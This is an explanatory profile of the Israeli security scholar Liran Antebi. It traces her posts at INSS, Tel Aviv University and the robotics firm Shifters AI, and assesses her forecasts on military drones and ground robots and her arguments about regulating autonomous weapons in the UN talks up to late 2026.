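# Liran Antebi: career and work on military robotics, artificial intelligence and Israeli national security

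## Who is Liran Antebi, and what posts has she held?

Liran Antebi is an Israeli security scholar and former air force officer who studies military robots, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). She worked for about a decade at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, where she directed the program on advanced technologies. She now holds posts at Tel Aviv University and at Shifters AI, a defence robotics company. People read her work partly because she started early, in a country whose army relies heavily on drones, and partly because she has advised the defence ministry, which buys them.

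In Antebi's field, an unmanned system is a vehicle or aircraft with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it operates by itself. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Many unmanned systems are not autonomous weapons. For example, a quadcopter that a soldier flies through a window is unmanned, but the soldier picks the target. A machine can also be autonomous in only some functions. It may find its own way up a staircase while an operator controls the shooting.

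Ariel Levy (2024), in *The UAV Threat Is Growing*, a Hebrew-language interview with Antebi for the news site Davar, described unmanned aircraft ranging from winged models that dive into their targets to tiny drones that carry a few dozen grams of explosive. Israel adopted such aircraft early. Antebi (2017), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Asymmetric Warfare*, dated the turning point to the 2006 Lebanon war, the first war in which unmanned aircraft flew more hours than manned fighters.

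### The institute

INSS is outside the Israeli government by design. Israel's leaders failed to foresee the October 1973 attack that began the Yom Kippur War. According to INSS's own history, one explanation was that no institution outside the establishment had taken on the task of examining the assumptions behind government policy. Tel Aviv University decided to create one, which opened in early 1978 under Aharon Yariv, a retired general and former head of Military Intelligence who insisted on complete independence.

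In 2006, when the centre was short of money, the businessman Frank Lowy put in capital, became chairman and gave the institute its current name. That year it also became what INSS calls an external institute of Tel Aviv University. It uses the university's name and has premises on its grounds, but runs its own finances and administration.

This independence covers INSS's funding and control, but some of its people come from government and the military. Tamir Hayman, who became its head in May 2024, had served in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) for 34 years and had run its Intelligence Directorate. INSS's *Vision and Mission* describes its researchers as a mix of academics, strategists and practitioners from government and the military, and lists government and the defence establishment among the decision makers for whom the institute designs policy options. Fellows at INSS are free to criticise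 the army but work fairly close to it, and Antebi, a reserve officer with a doctorate, is a typical case.

### From the air force to a research program

Antebi served as an officer in the Israeli Air Force. By January 2017 she held the rank of major and had been a reservist since 2004, according to *Liran Antebi* (2017), a short biography from the Israeli press agency TPS. Neither that biography nor the one from her university gives her unit or her job, so it is hard to judge how much of her knowledge of drones comes from service and how much from study.

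Antebi earned all three of her degrees at Tel Aviv University. The first was in political science and the second in diplomacy and security studies, according to Utopia Fest's 2014 festival biography, *Liran Antebi*. She was still a doctoral candidate that year. By January 2017 she had her PhD, with a dissertation on how military robots affect democracies' use of force in asymmetric conflicts, wars between a state's army and a much weaker opponent.

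She advanced at INSS while she was writing it. She was a Neubauer research associate there in 2013-2014, and by 2014 she also managed the institute's program on technological forecasting. *Technology Forecasting and Policy Implications* (Zacks and Antebi, 2014) summarizes the recommendations for that program. In 2013 she also led an international project on the use of unmanned vehicles. *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, a report from CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist, calls the project the first of its kind. By the start of 2017 she was a research fellow.

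Antebi's best-known post, director of the Advanced Technologies and National Security Program at INSS, is also the hardest to date. Tel Aviv University's *Researchers* lists her as a former director but gives no years. The TPS biography of January 2017 lists the forecasting program but not this one, so she probably took it over later. CTech's *The problem is not with the weapon, it is with the AI* called her a "research fellow" in late 2022, and an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post called her a "senior researcher" in mid-2024. She could have held either title while running the program. Her directorship can therefore be dated only to some period between 2017 and the end of 2024.

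In 2019 INSS convened a team of experts on AI policy, and their work led to Antebi's INSS memorandum of February 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*. On July 30, 2023, the institute held a conference on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and sound). The speakers came from technology companies, universities and the security industry. Antebi and two colleagues, Inbar Noy-Freifeld and Yarden Assraf, wrote up the results in INSS's *Generative AI and National Security*.

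According to that summary, the participants agreed that the IDF does not lead in AI as it once led in cyber warfare, and that private business now leads instead. They blamed slow bureaucracy, the difficulty of keeping skilled people, and a habit of secrecy that leaves separate security bodies building similar systems without telling each other. One participant proposed a "Manhattan Project" for Israeli AI. These were the participants' views, and Antebi did not necessarily share all of them. Much of the purpose of such a program is to bring together people who seldom share information and to record their discussions for officials. INSS has continued to work on the topic since she left the directorship. In the summer of 2026 it published on chip manufacturing, the economics of AI computing and the Israeli drone industry.

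Antebi also continued to write regularly about drones. In February 2023, she and Amikam Norkin, a former commander of the air force, urged Israel in an article to treat drones as a new layer in its air defences. In May 2024, seven months into the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Antebi (2024) wrote in *The Escalation in the Drone War between Hezbollah and Israel* that the army was still struggling to detect and intercept explosive drones from Lebanon.

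### Teaching and advice

Antebi has taught alongside her research for most of this time. As a teaching fellow at Tel Aviv University, she gave two courses, which TPS lists as the revolution in military affairs and the paradox of power. The first is the theory that new technology can abruptly change the character of war once armies reorganise around it. The second usually refers to the puzzle of strong states failing to defeat far weaker enemies. The courses reasonably summarise her interests in what an army gains from superior technology and why it so often gains less than expected. She still lectures regularly at academic institutions, according to Tel Aviv University.

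According to her university biography, Antebi has consulted for Israel's Ministry of Economy and advised technology startups, which it does not name. The biography also lists her as a participant in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an expert group whose work contributed to talks at the United Nations. CTech's 2022 interview mentions that she also advised the Ministry of Defense but could not discuss the details, so outsiders cannot compare her advice to the ministry with her published work.

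In the mid-2024 interview with the Israeli site Walla, published in English by The Jerusalem Post, Antebi recalled a "fight" with people in the defence system over small drones, which she had been researching since 2013. She said that when she raised the threat at conferences, they told her drones were a drop in the rain of rockets. On October 7, 2023, Hamas used drones to drop explosives on the observation towers along the Gaza border and blinded the crews in them.

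This is her own account, given after the event, and people tend to remember events in their own favour. It has some support, because Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, had reported gaps in the country's readiness for drones in 2017 and again in 2021. In the same interview, Antebi conceded that an attack on the towers had not occurred to her, because she had not realised that they had no protection at all.

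### Where she works now

Antebi left her main post at INSS sometime after mid-August 2024, when Levy still introduced her as being from the institute. By the first days of January 2025, Calcalist's *Space has become the most important battlefield in regional wars* described her as a senior research fellow at Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security. The university calls her a "Senior Visiting Researcher". In September 2025 she spoke at Calcalist's AI conference as vice president of strategy at Shifters AI and a senior researcher at the university; CTech's *Liran Antebi* dates the report to September 8.

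The Israeli news site Ynet still placed her at INSS in February 2026, but Tel Aviv University's page lists the directorship as a past job. The university's page is the better authority on the directorship because she works there. She may have kept a looser tie to INSS, but Ynet more likely used an old label, as newspapers often do with people they have quoted for years. No statement from INSS settles the point.

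Ofer Ballin and Assaf Chaprak founded Shifters in 2023. The company has its headquarters in Washington and does its research and development in Israel. It makes four-legged robots, called TRUST, and the software that controls them, called RITA. The robots are meant to enter tunnels and suspicious buildings before people do. Drones have done something similar for armies in the air, but the ground is much harder because robots have to deal with rubble, stairs and unmapped rooms, and today each one often needs its own operator.

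According to TechTime's *Shifters Raises $10.2 Million* (2026), the company's solution is to move more of the work into software. An operator states an objective in ordinary language. The software splits it into smaller tasks, assigns them to several robots and revises the plan as conditions change, while each robot navigates the ground in front of it on its own. The computing happens on board because a robot underground cannot rely on an outside connection.

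Shifters calls its approach supervised autonomy, meaning that the robots act by themselves under human oversight. The Jerusalem Post reports that they can carry anything from cameras and scanners to "armed configurations operated by a human". By the definition above, even an armed version is not an autonomous weapon system, because the robot moves autonomously but a person controls the weapon. That control depends on the operator's link to the robot, and Chaprak says that "you cannot assume communications will always be available". In its public descriptions, the company does not explain what an armed robot does when the link drops.

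In June 2026 Shifters announced $10.2 million in seed funding, in a round led by Ace Capital Partners that brought its total funding to $15 million. The company plans to use the money to develop its AI further, prepare for manufacturing and expand in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, according to Ynetnews' *Shifters raises $10.2 million to put AI-powered robots on the front lines*. Shifters also says it has run demonstrations and pilot programs with defence organisations and is working with Israel's Ministry of Defense and the ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development. It made these claims while announcing the investment and did not give the size or terms of any contract.

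The same directorate also works with Antebi's other employer, the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop. They are partners in the International DefenseTech Summit, an industry gathering where the directorate's chief technology officer gave the speech published as Israel Ministry of Defense's *The Global Chip War is Another Critical Front* (2025). Both of Antebi's present posts are therefore in organisations that work with the ministry she has advised. Such overlaps are common in a country of Israel's size, and this one is not evidence that she played a part in either relationship.

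Her executive post now gives her a commercial interest in the technology she writes about, whether or not she owns shares. In August 2026 the business database Startupim listed her as vice president for AI policy and strategy in its entry *Shifters AI*. The company is small, with about twenty employees according to the same entry, and its prospects depend on armies deciding that they need ground robots.

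Antebi's company role is relevant to her talk at the Calcalist conference, where she said that ground robots were still rare on the battlefield but that this was about to change, because ground forces were eager for them and the machines were improving fast. She may well be right, but a company in this business would want generals to believe it. She also said that autonomous vehicles can perform every known mission, which is hard to reconcile with TechTime's account of ground robots that in many cases still need close human supervision. CTech printed her company title next to her remarks, so its readers could take her commercial interest into account. Tel Aviv University's biography mentions startups only in general terms, which gives readers less information about that interest.

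Shifters was founded in 2023. Antebi's work on unmanned vehicles in 2013, her dissertation, her forecasting work and the 2021 memorandum all came earlier, so her interest in the company does not apply to them. For those years, the influences to consider are her reserve service and her unpublished work for the Ministry of Defense.

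## What did her early research on military robots and forecasting argue?

Antebi's doctoral dissertation, which TPS lists as *Robots Warriors in the Service of Democracy*, examined how a democracy's use of force changes when it can send machines instead of soldiers. Her public biographies do not give its exact year, supervisor, cases or conclusions. Her articles and interviews from around that time address the same question and are the best public guide to her answer, though the thesis may go further.

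Elected leaders suffer politically when soldiers die, and those deaths are hardest to justify in a long campaign against an opponent who does not threaten the country's survival. Sending robots in first reduces the political damage. Leaders might then use force in situations where they would once have held back, or use it differently, for example in many small strikes instead of one large operation.

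### Does cheaper force mean more war?

Antebi (2013), in *Who Will Stop the Robots?*, argued that the main advantage of unmanned systems for liberal democracies is lower risk to soldiers. She added that small, precise machines suit fighting in cities, where they can reduce harm to civilians. She also expected them to save money eventually, once one person could operate many of them. Part of the saving is that a state does not have to support a bereaved family when a robot is destroyed.

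Armies were already acting on these advantages. According to figures Antebi collected, the United States entered Afghanistan in 2001 with a small number of unarmed drones and had more than 8,000 unmanned aircraft about ten years later. She reported that Israel flew 15,000 unmanned and 12,000 manned hours in the 2006 Lebanon war.

Few of these machines were robots by Antebi's definition, which requires sensors to detect changes in the surroundings, a processor to decide on a response, and some means of acting on the decision. If a person makes the decisions, the machine is only an unmanned tool. She also sorted machines by how much they do alone, from a remote-controlled toy car to a system that receives a target from a person and plans and carries out the whole mission. The American Predator drone of 2012 was somewhere in between. It took off and landed with a high level of autonomy, but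 a person in a control room, usually in the United States, identified the target and guided the attack. Unmanned machines therefore made using force politically easier well before they were fully autonomous, because this only required their crews to be somewhere safe.

The main argument against such machines is that leaders will use force more often if they have less to lose by it. Antebi presented a version of this argument by Peter Singer, an American expert on military robots. By 2010 the United States had carried out 118 unmanned attacks in Pakistan, twice the number of manned strikes that opened the Kosovo operation in the 1990s, yet people called only the Kosovo operation a war. Singer suggested several possible reasons: the CIA ran the strikes instead of the military, Congress never voted on them, and the public may not have felt that attacks without American casualties involved any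 sacrifice. Any of these would make it easier for a government to fight without the usual debate.

Antebi took seriously the worry that robots make killing too easy, and cited a count of about 300 drone attacks approved by the Obama administration that killed 2,500 people, 153 of them civilians. She replied that armies have always looked for ways to strike from further away, and that drones continue a trend that includes the precision missiles of the 1990s, which aircraft could fire from beyond the reach of air defences.

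This is a reasonable answer to people who find remote killing uniquely wrong, but a weaker one to Singer, because each earlier increase in distance may also have made force easier to order. A pilot firing from long range still takes some risk, but a Predator operator in the United States takes almost none.

In a 2018 profile in The Jerusalem Post, Antebi indicated more directly that robots change decisions about force. She said an American president weighs a targeted killing by drone differently from an operation that might endanger a crew. "Not having to worry about their safety changes the way operations are executed," she explained, and it also affects how leaders think and, in the end, policy. She did not say whether leaders would use force more often.

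Eli Ben-Meir, a former head of intelligence analysis in the IDF, was more specific at a 2019 conference in Tel Aviv where Antebi also spoke. He said that robots might change decisions about when to launch an operation in Gaza and how far to take it. The Jerusalem Post explained that leaders who hesitated to go deep into Gaza for fear of losing 500 to 1,000 soldiers might go ahead if fewer were exposed. Ben-Meir presented the lower risk to soldiers as a benefit, but his example also clearly illustrates the objection.

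In their forecasting work, Zacks and Antebi suggested, by contrast, that unmanned systems could make it harder to achieve a classic military decision (a clear defeat of the enemy), which would reduce the temptation to start a full campaign. This is compatible with Singer's point if robots encourage small strikes but discourage large wars.

Israel's experience since then complicates both views. After the October 7 attack, Israel sent ground forces deep into Gaza and lost several hundred soldiers there. The number of casualties a democracy will accept seems to depend heavily on how threatened it feels, and robots matter most to the decision when the threat is modest.

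### A forecast for 2033

INSS set up its program on Technology Forecasting and Policy Implications in 2012, on the premise that governments can and must plan around the technology likely to exist twenty years ahead. According to Zacks and Antebi, neither Israel's government nor its defence establishment recognised such planning as a policy tool. The institute chose unmanned military systems as a trial case and 2033 as the target year.

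The researchers estimated how fast and in what direction a set of underlying technologies, including AI, communications and energy sources, would develop, according to UPI's *Israelis urged to prepare for battlefields dominated by robots* (2014). From this they concluded that by 2033 autonomous systems would be able to plan almost any tactical military task and unmanned systems would be able to carry out almost any. The machines would usually work in groups, some of them swarms. Antebi's own estimate was a little more cautious. UPI quoted her as saying that unmanned systems would manage 70-80 percent of "classic military tasks" within two decades. Human fighters would still perform specific tasks reserved for them on moral and ethical grounds.

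About 25 professionals from fields relevant to public policy then worked out what Israel should do about it. They used Imen-Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to shape a desired future by having experts give their views over several rounds. The participants asked questions online, answered one another, rated the answers and explained their ratings. The group's highest-ranked proposals became twenty direct recommendations, and Zacks and Antebi added five more from the general course of the discussion.

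The December 2014 summary recommended that Israel make a large shift towards unmanned systems, funded by cutting the budgets of manned forces, while keeping a core of manned units. It recommended bringing unmanned systems into service faster and using them more widely to gather intelligence. It also recommended that Israel prepare for enemies with unmanned weapons of their own, work with other countries to keep such weapons from terrorists, and help write any treaties on unmanned systems to protect its own interests.

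Zacks and Antebi found that Israel was adopting unmanned systems from the bottom up, with no overall policy. They proposed a civilian administration with power over budgets and regulation, and a military body to plan research, procurement and training. Where law and ethics had not caught up with autonomous systems, they advised starting with uncontroversial jobs such as intelligence and logistics. They also thought a large unmanned force could reduce the need for reserve combat soldiers enough that the era of the reserve army might end.

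Zacks and Antebi admitted that the exercise was small and short. The policy group took the forecast as its starting point, so its agreement on what to do isn't evidence that the forecast was right. Some of the advice, such as giving "ongoing thought" to a country's unmanned arsenal, hardly needed a forecast of 2033. The program showed that a forecast can lead to recommendations, but INSS would have needed a second group working without the forecast to show that it leads to better ones.

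This study is probably the "international project" on unmanned vehicles that CTech says Antebi led in 2013. The summary is labelled "demonstration program 2013", and iHLS's *INSS: The Future of Unmanned Systems*, a report on the conference that presented the work, calls her the research director. Globes' *Developing robots for warfare* also called the study's position paper "first-of-its-kind", much as CTech described the project. But neither the summary nor the press coverage mentions partners abroad, so it is unclear why CTech called the project "international".

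### How the forecast has fared

The forecast about groups of machines is worth testing because it is specific and most of the twenty years have passed. As UPI described it, hundreds of devices of different kinds would communicate in real time, adapt to changes and achieve the desired result with no person on the scene.

Drones have spread as widely as the study expected. According to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, they have defined the battlefield in Ukraine, where small drones find tanks and infantry vehicles and signal their positions to artillery and attack drones. Antebi wrote in July 2024 that the war had given unmanned aircraft an enormous boost. On the ground, Israel has used the Panda, an unmanned armoured bulldozer, for "countless combat hours", according to Ynetnews' *Bots over boots*.

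Cooperation between machines has come more slowly. The drones in Ukraine share information, but they are still some way from organising themselves in the hundreds. The Ynetnews report describes one operator controlling several platforms as "the next stage" for Israel's ground systems, and even then the operator would approve the courses of action that the software recommends. *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, from JISS, another Israeli think tank, still describes swarms that work across land, sea and air as a future development. So far the study looks right about the number of machines and too optimistic about how independently they would work together, though its forecast runs to 2033.

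*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in the Israel Defense Forces*, an article published at about the same time in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, disputed even the first part in Israel's case. It argued that the IDF's reliance on unmanned aircraft was unlikely to spread to the rest of the military. The Panda's record is evidence against that view, but the Panda is only one type of vehicle.

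Antebi's timetable may also have slipped. Her 2013 forecast looked about twenty years ahead, but in a chapter published in 2019 she wrote that autonomous weapons could become central to warfare within about two decades, or by around 2039. The two forecasts are about different things, though, since an army can be able to use autonomous systems for years before it relies on them as weapons.

Zacks and Antebi's least accurate forecast was about surprise attacks. They reasoned that constant surveillance, fast analysis of large amounts of data and quick decisions would make tactical surprise difficult, and that leaders would have less reason to try it as they gradually realised this. The war in Ukraine partly supports their forecast, because armour is hard to hide from so many drones. But on October 7 Hamas surprised Israel on one of the most closely watched borders in the world, partly by blinding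 its observation towers.

The reasoning depended on the sensors surviving and on people interpreting the data correctly. Zacks and Antebi called the decline of surprise only a possibility and listed it among trends beyond the technology forecast, but it was still dangerous for a defence planner to count on. The end of the reserve army has not come either, as Israel called up hundreds of thousands of reservists after the attack.

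### Drones in the hands of armed groups

The summary's advice to prepare for enemy drones has held up much better, and Antebi had argued for it before the study appeared. Her 2013 article noted that a Hezbollah drone had entered Israeli airspace in October 2012 and that Israel had foiled Hamas attempts to operate drones the following month. She wrote that anyone could buy the parts for a few hundred dollars and that armed groups could adapt them for attacks.

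She also warned that an army's own drones could become a weakness. Students from Texas had used equipment worth less than $1,000 to take control of a drone, and Hezbollah claimed that it had ambushed Israeli naval commandos in 1997 after intercepting images from an Israeli unmanned aircraft. These examples qualify the idea that robots favour the richer side in an asymmetric conflict. Although the state gets better machines, the weaker side gains more from each fall in price because it had no air force to begin with.

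For some years the state's advantage seemed to hold. In her 2017 chapter on asymmetric warfare, subtitled *Maintaining the Advantage of the State Actor*, Antebi noted that Hezbollah had failed in its few attempts to attack Israel with aircraft carrying explosives. By 2019 she spoke more urgently in public. At the Tel Aviv conference, she reminded the audience of the State Comptroller's 2017 findings. She said Israel was improving its defences, but through a slow and bureaucratic process, while Hamas and Hezbollah could produce new threats without such a process.

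By late 2022 her emphasis had changed, and CTech summarised her view as being that people should fear the technology running attack drones rather than the drones themselves. That may prove right over a longer period, but less than a year later the drones that did the damage on the Gaza border were simple ones that needed no advanced AI.

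## What does she argue about autonomous weapons and their regulation?

Antebi thinks that states are very unlikely to agree on an effective ban on autonomous weapons, and that Israel has no reason to support one. She also argues that the danger comes from the software that makes the decisions, whether or not it controls a weapon, and that the debate therefore concentrates on the wrong thing.

### How the UN talks work

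States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The convention is general, and its detailed rules are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Antebi explained in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that a protocol binds only the states that join it. A state can therefore belong to the CCW, help write a protocol and then stay out of it. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), so any one of them can block an agreement.

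The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In 2016 the member states decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which Antebi read as a sign that a new protocol was possible. Financial problems delayed the group's first meeting from August to November 2017. According to her 2021 INSS memorandum, the group had still not agreed on a definition of the weapons by 2020.

In 2018 Antebi defined autonomous weapon systems broadly, as unmanned systems or robots that can carry out military missions, including the use of lethal force, with little or no human involvement. She distinguishes them from automatic weapons such as landmines, which explode under enough weight no matter who steps on them. An autonomous system can combine several sensor readings, such as heat and movement, and fire selectively.

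The word "little" in the definition affects how many weapons count as autonomous. Antebi (2019), in *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cited a 2016 study of 256 autonomous systems that armies were using or that were in the last stages of development. Only 130 could find a target without a person, and only 27 of those could also decide to attack it. None could adapt to a new environment without human help, although Antebi wrote in the same chapter that an autonomous system can work in unfamiliar surroundings. Depending on the test, the study therefore covers 256 autonomous weapons, 27 or none. Diplomats' disagreement about the definition is partly about how many existing weapons a treaty would cover.

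### A missed opportunity in 2015

In *The UN and Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Missed Opportunity?*, published by INSS in June 2015, Antebi criticised a week of talks held in Geneva two months earlier. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on the weapons, had published a report before the talks and held five events alongside them. Antebi thought that its concerns had set the tone and that nobody had presented the case for the weapons.

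The Human Rights Watch report dealt mainly with accountability. The threat of prosecution is supposed to deter soldiers, commanders and politicians from committing war crimes. A court cannot meaningfully punish a robot, and it makes little sense to prosecute an engineer for deaths that happen years after the design work. Antebi replied that other technologies raise the same problem. The United States had recently allowed self-driving trucks on its highways but still required a human driver on board, partly because nobody had settled who would be liable for an accident.

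She argued for autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that they would lower the risk to soldiers and reduce harm to civilians, benefits she had claimed for unmanned systems in 2013. She also thought they might let the UN expand its own peacekeeping forces without borrowing national troops. She added that programmers could, in principle, write the laws of war into the machines, which would then do only what their programming allowed.

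She had become more cautious about this last point by 2021. In the memorandum chapter that uses autonomous weapons as a test case for AI, she described two legal principles that are hard to program. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, and she noted that people also fail to do this. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target. That value changes as a battle develops, and Antebi wrote that it was difficult to assess with the systems available at the time.

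The second missed opportunity, in her view, was a discussion of limits on AI in general. She cited warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and wrote that uncontrolled autonomous systems could threaten far more people than armed robots would. But the Geneva delegates could hardly have held that discussion because, as Antebi pointed out in 2018, the CCW covers only conventional weapons, and its basis in the laws of war makes it hard to bring in other subjects. Her criticism applies better to the UN as a whole than to these talks.

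### Why she expects no effective ban

By 2018 Antebi had shifted her focus from what the talks left out to whether they could succeed. She counted 26 countries in favour of a ban, most of them neither powerful nor technologically advanced. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed changing international law. The American delegation said the existing laws of war were strong enough, while the Russians called the debate speculative and "cut off from reality".

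In the 2019 chapter, she put the chance of an effective system of control at "next to zero". She reasoned that lasting arms control has historically needed the support of most or all of the major powers. She also argued that it needs somebody to check compliance and punish violations, and that there is no authority above states to do this. Even a treaty that met these conditions might achieve little, because the software that makes a weapon autonomous also has civilian uses. If states restrict only the armed version, the civilian version can still be adapted for weapons.

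She expected demand for autonomous weapons to grow. They can fire faster and more accurately than people, obey orders absolutely, and feel no hunger, fear or tiredness. Human Rights Watch regards this lack of feeling as a danger, because compassion sometimes stops a soldier from killing a civilian. Absolute obedience has a similar drawback, because the weapon, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an unlawful order.

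In the chapter, Antebi mainly complained that lawyers and ethicists dominated a debate that should also cover international power. Even long-range weapons needed people to think and decide. If machines take over much of that work, a large population will matter less to a country's military strength. She therefore suggested in the memorandum that AI could make small countries more powerful, which helps explain why a country of Israel's size might want these weapons.

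Her argument about the major powers is strong, but it depends on what "effective" means. The 2015 article listed cluster bombs among the weapons that the CCW limits, but a separate 2008 treaty bans them, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined it. Russia has since used cluster bombs widely in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine, much as Antebi's reasoning would predict. But more than 100 states have given them up. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not restrain the leading military powers, though it could still reduce the number of countries that buy such weapons from them.

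In 2018 she also mentioned a way to regulate autonomous weapons without a new protocol. States might come to agree that existing norms already require human involvement in the use of weapons. That rule could then bind every country, including those outside the CCW.

### Her advice to Israel

Antebi's 2018 article considers a ban in terms of Israel's interests and is not a neutral assessment of whether one would be good for the world. Israel makes, uses and exports weapons that a treaty might cover. One is the Harop, an aircraft that can circle, find a target by its radar signals and destroy itself by crashing into it, all without human involvement. Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop in a strike in Nagorno-Karabakh that killed seven people. Some call them the first victims of a "killer robot", though it is not known whether the aircraft was operating autonomously.

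Israel's official position in April 2018 was that weapons do not "make decisions by themselves". It held that people remain responsible because they design the weapons with the law in mind and a commander decides whether and how to use them. Antebi concluded that Israel had no incentive to support an advance ban or any limit that went beyond existing law. She also worried that a ban might bind Israel but not enemies such as Iran, which is outside the convention.

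This risk is small under the CCW's rules, because Israel could block a protocol or choose not to join it. The greater risk, which Antebi recognised, is political. Israel's international standing is fragile, so it would struggle to hold out against most of the other members. She advised Israel to work with states that have similar interests, including the United States, Britain, India and South Korea. If the United States and Russia rejected or left the process, Israel could more easily do the same.

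She also wanted Israel to follow the laws of war strictly and be as transparent as possible, partly because this would make it harder for others to impose limits that did not suit Israel. She proposed that Israel adopt its own public rules to guide manufacturers and give commanders clear instructions. She thought such rules were more likely than an international agreement to change how armies use the weapons.

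She modelled her proposal on an American directive that, by her account, told Pentagon units not to buy or use weapons without a human in the operating loop. A commentary in The Jerusalem Post gives the directive's standard as "appropriate human judgment", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack. Antebi also wanted Israel to keep the right to cancel its rules if international events required it. This option makes the proposal easier for a defence ministry to accept but gives other countries much less reassurance than a treaty would.

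### The expert panel

CTech wrote in 2022 that Antebi had advised the UN as a member of iPRAW, which makes the panel sound more official than it was. According to iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), the panel gave information to the governmental experts but was independent of them and had no official role in the CCW. The German Foreign Office funded the panel, and a research institute in Berlin organised it with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. It began work in March 2017, with members from engineering, law, ethics, political science and military analysis.

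Members could use what they heard at the meetings but could not reveal who had said it, so Antebi's own contribution is not on the public record. The members tried to reach the panel's conclusions by consensus, but those conclusions are not necessarily hers.

In its 2017 report on the technology, the panel concluded that computational methods, the term it preferred to "AI", probably cannot replace human judgement in the use of force. It was particularly concerned about errors that build up. An attack takes several steps, including finding, identifying and striking a target, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. For example, if each of five independent steps went right 99 times in 100, about one attack in twenty would still go wrong.

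The panel also said that commanders need to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but that an enemy who can predict this too can deceive the weapon.

It made three recommendations for any future regulation:

- States should consider carefully which decisions people may hand over to a machine, and should build human control into the design.
- Commanders should have to think ahead about what they are committing a system to do, set limits on it and supervise it during the mission.
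- Regulators should use the known limits of the technology to identify when a human operator must take part in the decision.

None of these calls for a total ban, and all fit Antebi's view that people should look closely at the software. The panel differed from her in emphasis. It was working out what good international rules might contain, while Antebi, writing a year or two later, doubted that states would agree on any and advised Israel to write its own.

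### Is the problem the weapon or the AI?

Antebi summarized her view in the CTech interview: "the problem is not with the weapon, it is with the AI". She said she had been one of the first, at least in Israel, to argue this. The article is undated, but the phrase "as we approach 2023" places it in late 2022.

She mainly compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. She said people judge the weapons harshly because they are lethal, but an autonomous car or a household robot can also kill. She thought the important question was whether the AI works, and said it has to be "fine and perfect" before anyone uses it, with or without a weapon attached. She also objected to private companies settling the ethical questions. "Who will decide for me, Tesla engineers?" she asked. She wanted the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to pass laws, but said its members did not know how to deal with such difficult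 technology.

The comparison works well for accidents, because a vision system that mistakes a child for a shadow is dangerous in both a car and a drone, and the same engineering may fix both. The comparison also supports her point about software spreading between civilian and military use.

The comparison with cars works less well for deliberate killing. A car that kills someone has failed, so better AI should mean fewer deaths, but a weapon that kills the person it selected has worked as its makers intended. Better AI may spare bystanders, but it also makes the weapon more useful for killing, and it does not settle whether a machine should choose who dies. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, made this objection in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with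 better technology".

*Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2023, argues that autonomous weapons could help Israel automate uses of force against Palestinians that are often unlawful. The organisation accuses Israel of apartheid, which Israel rejects. The reasoning applies to any government that uses force illegally, because software that works perfectly will carry out an unlawful policy more efficiently. Antebi's formula doesn't cover this case, because the fault lies with the user rather than with the weapon or the AI.

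Weapons also face enemies with good reason to trick them, whereas other drivers seldom try to trick a self-driving car. The iPRAW panel warned that someone who understood a system's training data or its responses might deceive it in ways that would not work on a person. A weapon could therefore pass all its peacetime tests and still fail in combat.

Antebi used the word "perfect" in an interview and probably meant "very reliable". According to the panel, every part of a complex computational system has limits and points of failure, so a literal standard of perfection would rule out all autonomous weapons and all self-driving cars. She would then be supporting a wider ban than the one she advised Israel to oppose. If she meant "very reliable", somebody still has to decide how reliable is enough, and whether to judge the machine against an average soldier, a careful one or some absolute limit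 on civilian deaths.

This is a good reason to involve legislators, as she suggested. Engineers can measure an error rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful deaths a country should accept. The Knesset can regulate the Israeli army and Israeli exports, though not the weapons that other countries build and use.

Human supervision, the usual compromise, also becomes harder as the number of weapons grows. The Jerusalem Post commentary, which opposes a ban, says a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is clearly in control, but if the same soldier supervises 50 or 100, the approval becomes mostly symbolic. It proposes that people make the preliminary decisions and keep the ability to abort a mission, and that the state be the first to accept responsibility when something goes wrong. These limits on how armies use a weapon would be necessary even if the AI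 were excellent.

### The talks at the end of 2026

The CCW's member states held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set that year as the deadline for opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening them.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept "negotiate" in the text, and "elaborate" later replaced it. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger result, but the news reports agree on the outcome. States have until 2028 to elaborate "an instrument" by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will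 be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Antebi's forecast has held up well so far. Twelve years after the talks began there is no protocol, and the United States and Russia are the main obstacles, as she said they would be. NPR also listed Israel among the countries reluctant to accept binding rules, which is the position she recommended in 2018. She was less accurate about other countries, concluding from the records of the 2015 meeting that many did not take the idea of international limits seriously. By 2026 most of them wanted a treaty, though a binding protocol may be milder than the total ban that 26 countries supported in 2018.

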